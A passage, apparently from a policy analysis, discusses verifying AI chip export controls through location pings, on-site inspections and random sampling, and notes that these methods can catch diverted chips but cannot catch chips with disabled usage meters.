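CSET keeps physical inspections as a supplement to pings because pings have limits and someone has to follow up on suspicious results. Inspectors on site can determine whether a smuggler has taken a chip or a cable has failed. Avellar and Grunewald likewise suggest using pings first, following up with video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong, and reserving routine visits for high-risk exports. They also suggest that BIS could accredit independent auditors to do some of the work.

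Visiting sites with suspicious pings is a good way to catch smugglers, but it gives a poor estimate of how common smuggling is. If inspectors visit ten such sites and find chips missing at five, that does not mean half of all sites have missing chips. To estimate the overall share, BIS would also need to visit some sites chosen at random.

CSET's result applies to diverted chips, meaning chips that someone has moved to a place or user the rules forbid, and can't be carried over to altered chips. Suppose 1,000 accelerators have disabled usage meters but are all in their approved data centres. Each would sign its reply and return it on time, so the pings would have an s of zero for this kind of alteration and would find no altered chips per dollar, however little they cost.

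An ordinary site visit would be little better at finding altered chips. Inspectors who count chips and check serial numbers can notice that chips are missing, but they can't detect a changed circuit, because the altered GPU has the same label as any other. To find the change, they would have to take chips away and examine the silicon, which costs far more than a visit. A comparison of methods for finding altered chips would therefore have to use different costs and detection rates from a comparison of methods for finding diverted chips.
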